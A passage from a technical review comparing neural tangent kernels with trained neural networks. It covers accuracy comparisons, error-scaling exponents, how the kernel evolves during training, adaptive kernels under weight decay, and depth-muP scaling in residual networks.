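| Convolutional, flattening | 66.8 | 60.7 | 77.5 | 71 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 77.0 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 85 |

The fully connected kernel beats its network by 12 points, but averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different initial weights closes the gap. Most of the network's disadvantage was therefore noise from its random initial weights, which the infinite-width kernel doesn't have. So a kernel outperforming a finite network is only weak evidence that fixed features are better.

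Whether the convolutional network with flattening is more accurate than the kernel depends on how the network is trained. The basic network is six points less accurate than the kernel, while the tuned one is almost eleven points more accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tuned network can exploit the sharing of filters across positions, which makes no difference to this kernel. To test this, they shifted the test images. The accuracy of a wide convolutional network fell as quickly as that of a fully connected one, while a narrower network trained with weight decay lost much less accuracy.

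A preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels raised the pooling kernel's accuracy to 83.2 per cent, which closed most of its gap to the networks. Because the gap also depends on how the images are prepared, a single comparison of accuracies is weak evidence of how much the two methods differ.

Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, instead compared networks of ordinary size with their own linearisations. They trained LeNet, an image classifier with about 60,000 weights, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, on 13,000 photographs of ten kinds of snake.

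| Network | Data | Trained network | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Digits | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | Digits | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet | Snakes | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Snakes | 57.0% | 39.2% |

Widening the networks narrows every gap, as the theory predicts, but a large gap remains on the harder tasks. The outputs of the standard LeNet and its linearisation also moved apart from the start of training.

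Samarin and colleagues take the gaps as support for the view that standard networks learn features. But the linearised models also fitted their training data badly, reaching only 42.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.7 per cent on the snakes. The standard-width linearisations may therefore have had too few useful features, or needed more training. In an extreme case of slow training, Lee and colleagues' linearised pooling network was still below 90 per cent on the training images after more than ten million steps. It reached about 70 per cent on the test images, seven points worse than the infinite-width kernel. So poor accuracy from a linearised network doesn't prove that the corresponding infinite-width kernel would do equally badly.

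### How error falls with more data

A more robust method is to compare how test error changes as the number of training examples N grows. The error often falls roughly as N^(−β), where a larger exponent β means a faster decline. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) argues that such exponents depend less on training settings than individual accuracies do.

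They trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses in realistic images that another model had generated to resemble CIFAR-10. They used the same optimiser for the network and its two kernels, and a scaling under which all three would coincide at infinite width.

| Model | β | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical kernel at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as many |
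| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as many |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as many |

If these trends continue, the network's lead over the infinite-width kernel will grow with the dataset. The network's exponent stayed higher than the kernel's when Vyas and colleagues made the network four times narrower or 16 times wider, changed the learning rate, removed momentum or dropped early stopping. Even with a learning rate ten times lower, the network's exponent was 0.262.

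As a network widens, it must eventually lose its advantage over the infinite-width kernel. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 images, the error first fell as width increased, then rose towards the kernel's error. The rise was stronger in a second task, in which networks with up to 4,096 channels learned from 1,000 photographs of house numbers whether a digit was odd or even. Under this scaling, a network of intermediate width therefore performs best.

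They also point out that networks are equivalent to kernels when the width is much larger than the number of training examples. In practice the width is usually much smaller than the number of examples, even in networks with more weights than examples.

These results come from two-class tasks with small images, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that they hold for every dataset. The exponents are good evidence that moving features help, but because the experiments vary the data and keep the architecture fixed, we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on depth.

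### When does the kernel change?

Recomputing the empirical kernel at different points in training shows when it becomes useful. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, did this for several networks, mainly a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network normally for a while, then replaced it with its linearisation around the current weights and trained only that.

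Normal training lasted 200 passes through the data. Linearising the network after three or four passes cut the error to a third or less of the initial kernel's error. Linearising after 30 to 90 passes gave about the same accuracy as training the real network to the end. So a kernel can describe much of training well once the network has had time to learn that kernel.

Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. Copies made at the very start of training ended in separate regions of low error, but copies made after two or three passes through the data ended in the same region, and mixing their final weights gave another good network. The kernel changed fastest before this point, then changed at a slower, constant speed.

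Vyas and colleagues dispute that the kernel learns quickly and then slows down. In their experiment, the kernel hardly improved during the first half of a pass through the training data. Its test error then followed a straight line on logarithmic axes until the network had fitted 95 per cent of that data. They say this is compatible with Fort and colleagues' measurements and that the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. If the error halves whenever training time increases tenfold, for example, nearly all the progress appears early on ordinary axes, but it looks steady on logarithmic ones.

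The amount of data used to learn the kernel also matters. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, extracted the final kernel from each, and used it for regression on 500 images. The kernels kept improving as the networks saw more images. But when they extracted a kernel from a network trained on 64,000 images and kept it fixed, its error fell only as N^(−0.097) with the number of examples N, while the network's error fell as N^(−0.307). A kernel matched the network only if it came from a network trained on the same number of examples. A kernel may therefore still be the right description of such a network, but it would have to depend on the whole training set.

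### Kernels that adapt to the data

In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) attempt to calculate such a kernel without first training the network. They study infinitely wide networks with the μP scaling of Yang and Hu, under which the features keep moving. They show that the final prediction can still be a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, as in kernel regression, but the similarities now depend on the labels.

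Weight decay makes this possible. For a ReLU network without biases and with the squared loss, the reason takes two lines. When training with weight decay of strength λ has come to rest, the pull of the data on each weight balances the decay, so

θ = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ)

Multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output by c^L, which implies that ⟨θ, ∇f(x)⟩ = L f(x). Putting the two together gives

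f(x) = (1/λL) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the tangent kernel at the final weights. Without weight decay nothing erases the influence of the initial weights, and the argument fails. In a test with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons and 300 photographs from two classes, Lauditi and colleagues found that the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions with weight decay but not without it.

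The formula isn't yet a method, because the final kernel is unknown. Lauditi and colleagues derive equations for it at infinite width. They also treat a variant of training that adds random noise to each step, so that the weights keep wandering among good solutions instead of settling on one. In this variant the kernel is the table Φ of similarities in the last hidden layer, and for the squared loss the prediction has the familiar form

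f(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (Φ + λT I)⁻¹ y

where φ(x) lists the similarities between x and the training examples, and T is the strength of the noise. The table Φ comes from an optimisation problem that contains the term

½γ² yᵀ (T I + Φ/λ)⁻¹ y

Minimising this term favours tables that give high similarity to examples with the same label. Other terms tie each layer's table to that of the layer below and keep every table near the values that random weights would produce. γ sets the balance between the label term and the others. As γ tends to zero, the labels lose their influence and Φ becomes the ordinary random-feature kernel.

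In this theory the layers determine one another's similarities. An upper layer can therefore build on what a lower layer has learned, which the fixed tangent kernel rules out. Lauditi and colleagues report that their adaptive kernels have lower test loss than the fixed kernels on benchmark datasets. The adaptive kernels also match other properties of trained networks, such as the similarities in the intermediate layers.

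The theory is limited in that it keeps the number of examples fixed while the width goes to infinity, which is the reverse of the usual situation in practice. Finding the kernel also requires solving for a table of values for all pairs of training examples in every layer, with random sampling at each step. For deep linear networks the equations can be solved exactly, and Lauditi and colleagues use the solution to track how much each layer's kernel overlaps with the task. This overlap is a natural measure of feature learning, though it isn't the same as accuracy on new inputs.

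### Keeping features moving at any depth

The μP scaling takes no account of depth. For residual networks, the missing ingredient is a branch scale of 1/√L. Greg Yang and colleagues, in *Tensor Programs VI*, and Bordelon, Noci and colleagues, in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2024), developed this scaling, which goes by the name depth-μP. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, analyse it for a network whose blocks each have one weight matrix:

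h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (1/√(Ln)) W_ℓ σ(h_(ℓ−1)), and f = (1/n) v · h_L

The learning rate is proportional to n and doesn't depend on L.

The argument for 1/√L resembles the one for width. At the start, each block adds a random correction of order 1/√L. Random corrections partly cancel, so L of them add up to about √L × 1/√L = 1. One step of gradient descent then changes the output of each block by

−(η/L) × (error) × (similarity) × g_ℓ

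where η is a fixed number, the similarity compares the activities entering the block before and after the step, and g_ℓ lists the sensitivities of the output. Each learned change is only of order 1/L, but the changes don't cancel in the way random ones do, and L of them also add up to order 1. With 100 blocks, the random correction of a block is about 0.1 and its learned change about 0.01, yet over the whole network the two effects have the same size.

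The same 1/√L factor kept an infinitely deep residual kernel from collapsing, but the features stayed fixed in that case. They move here because the output is multiplied by 1/n and the learning rate is larger.

The order of operations within a block also matters. If the block applies ReLU after the weight matrix instead of before it, every correction is positive or zero, so the corrections accumulate instead of cancelling. Yao and colleagues prove that the activities can then grow without bound as blocks are added, even with the factor 1/√L.

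The main practical prediction is that good settings transfer across depth. If learning has the same size at every depth, the best learning rate for a shallow network should be close to the best for a deep one, so engineers can tune the shallow network, which takes less compute. Yao and colleagues credit both earlier papers with showing that depth-μP makes this possible.

### An equation for infinitely deep training

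A description of training in this limit has to account for the same weights appearing in both the forward pass and, transposed, the backward pass. At the start of training, replacing the transposed matrix with an independent copy changes the squared sensitivities by only about 1/n, at any depth. After one training step, the replacement is no longer justified, even at infinite width, for the reason Yang and Littwin identified.

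Yao and colleagues found that depth removes this complication. The extra term in each block is of order 1/L², compared with 1/L for the ordinary learned change, so its sum over L blocks is of order 1/L and vanishes as the network deepens. The position ℓ/L then acts like a continuous time that runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. One random process describes the features moving forward through the network, another describes the sensitivities moving backward, and training makes each depend on the other. Yao and colleagues call this system neural feature dynamics.

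They prove that the outputs of real networks converge to this system as first the width and then the depth goes to infinity. The typical distance from the limit shrinks like 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, so quadrupling L halves the distance. The proof covers a fixed number of training steps on one example at a time and requires an activation with a smoothly changing slope, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that the equations have a solution and that the features from different training steps don't become redundant. This last condition held in measurements on CIFAR-10, although networks of width 512 came close to violating it. The theorem does not cover blocks with several layers, transformers or adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

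### Does the limit favour deeper networks?

If a limit exists, then beyond some depth, adding blocks changes the trained network very little. But the limit may be worse than a shallower network. Vyas and colleagues saw a similar problem with width, where their networks lost accuracy as they approached the infinite-width limit.

For depth, the evidence so far suggests the opposite. Yao and colleagues trained networks of width 128 and various depths on CIFAR-10.

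- Plain networks made little progress when they were deep, because the gradients vanished.
- Residual networks with μP but without the factor 1/√L eventually overfitted, for example at 16 blocks.
- Residual networks with depth-μP improved with depth on both the training and the test data.

In the last group, networks that used an independent copy of the initial weights for the backward pass trained almost identically to normal ones, as the theory predicts. Wider networks showed the same pattern.

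The improvement in test loss was observed but not derived from the theory. Each extra block also adds 16,384 weights at this width, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of having more weights. Yao and colleagues leave generalisation to future work and say that their results don't determine whether it improves or worsens when the extra term vanishes. They also say that how useful features form during training is not fully understood, citing the 2026 survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

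The proofs that depth reduces the number of training examples needed to learn hierarchical targets still come from a separate line of work, which uses its own networks and training schedules. Connecting these proofs to neural feature dynamics would require solving the equations of those dynamics for a hierarchical target and comparing the error at different depths.
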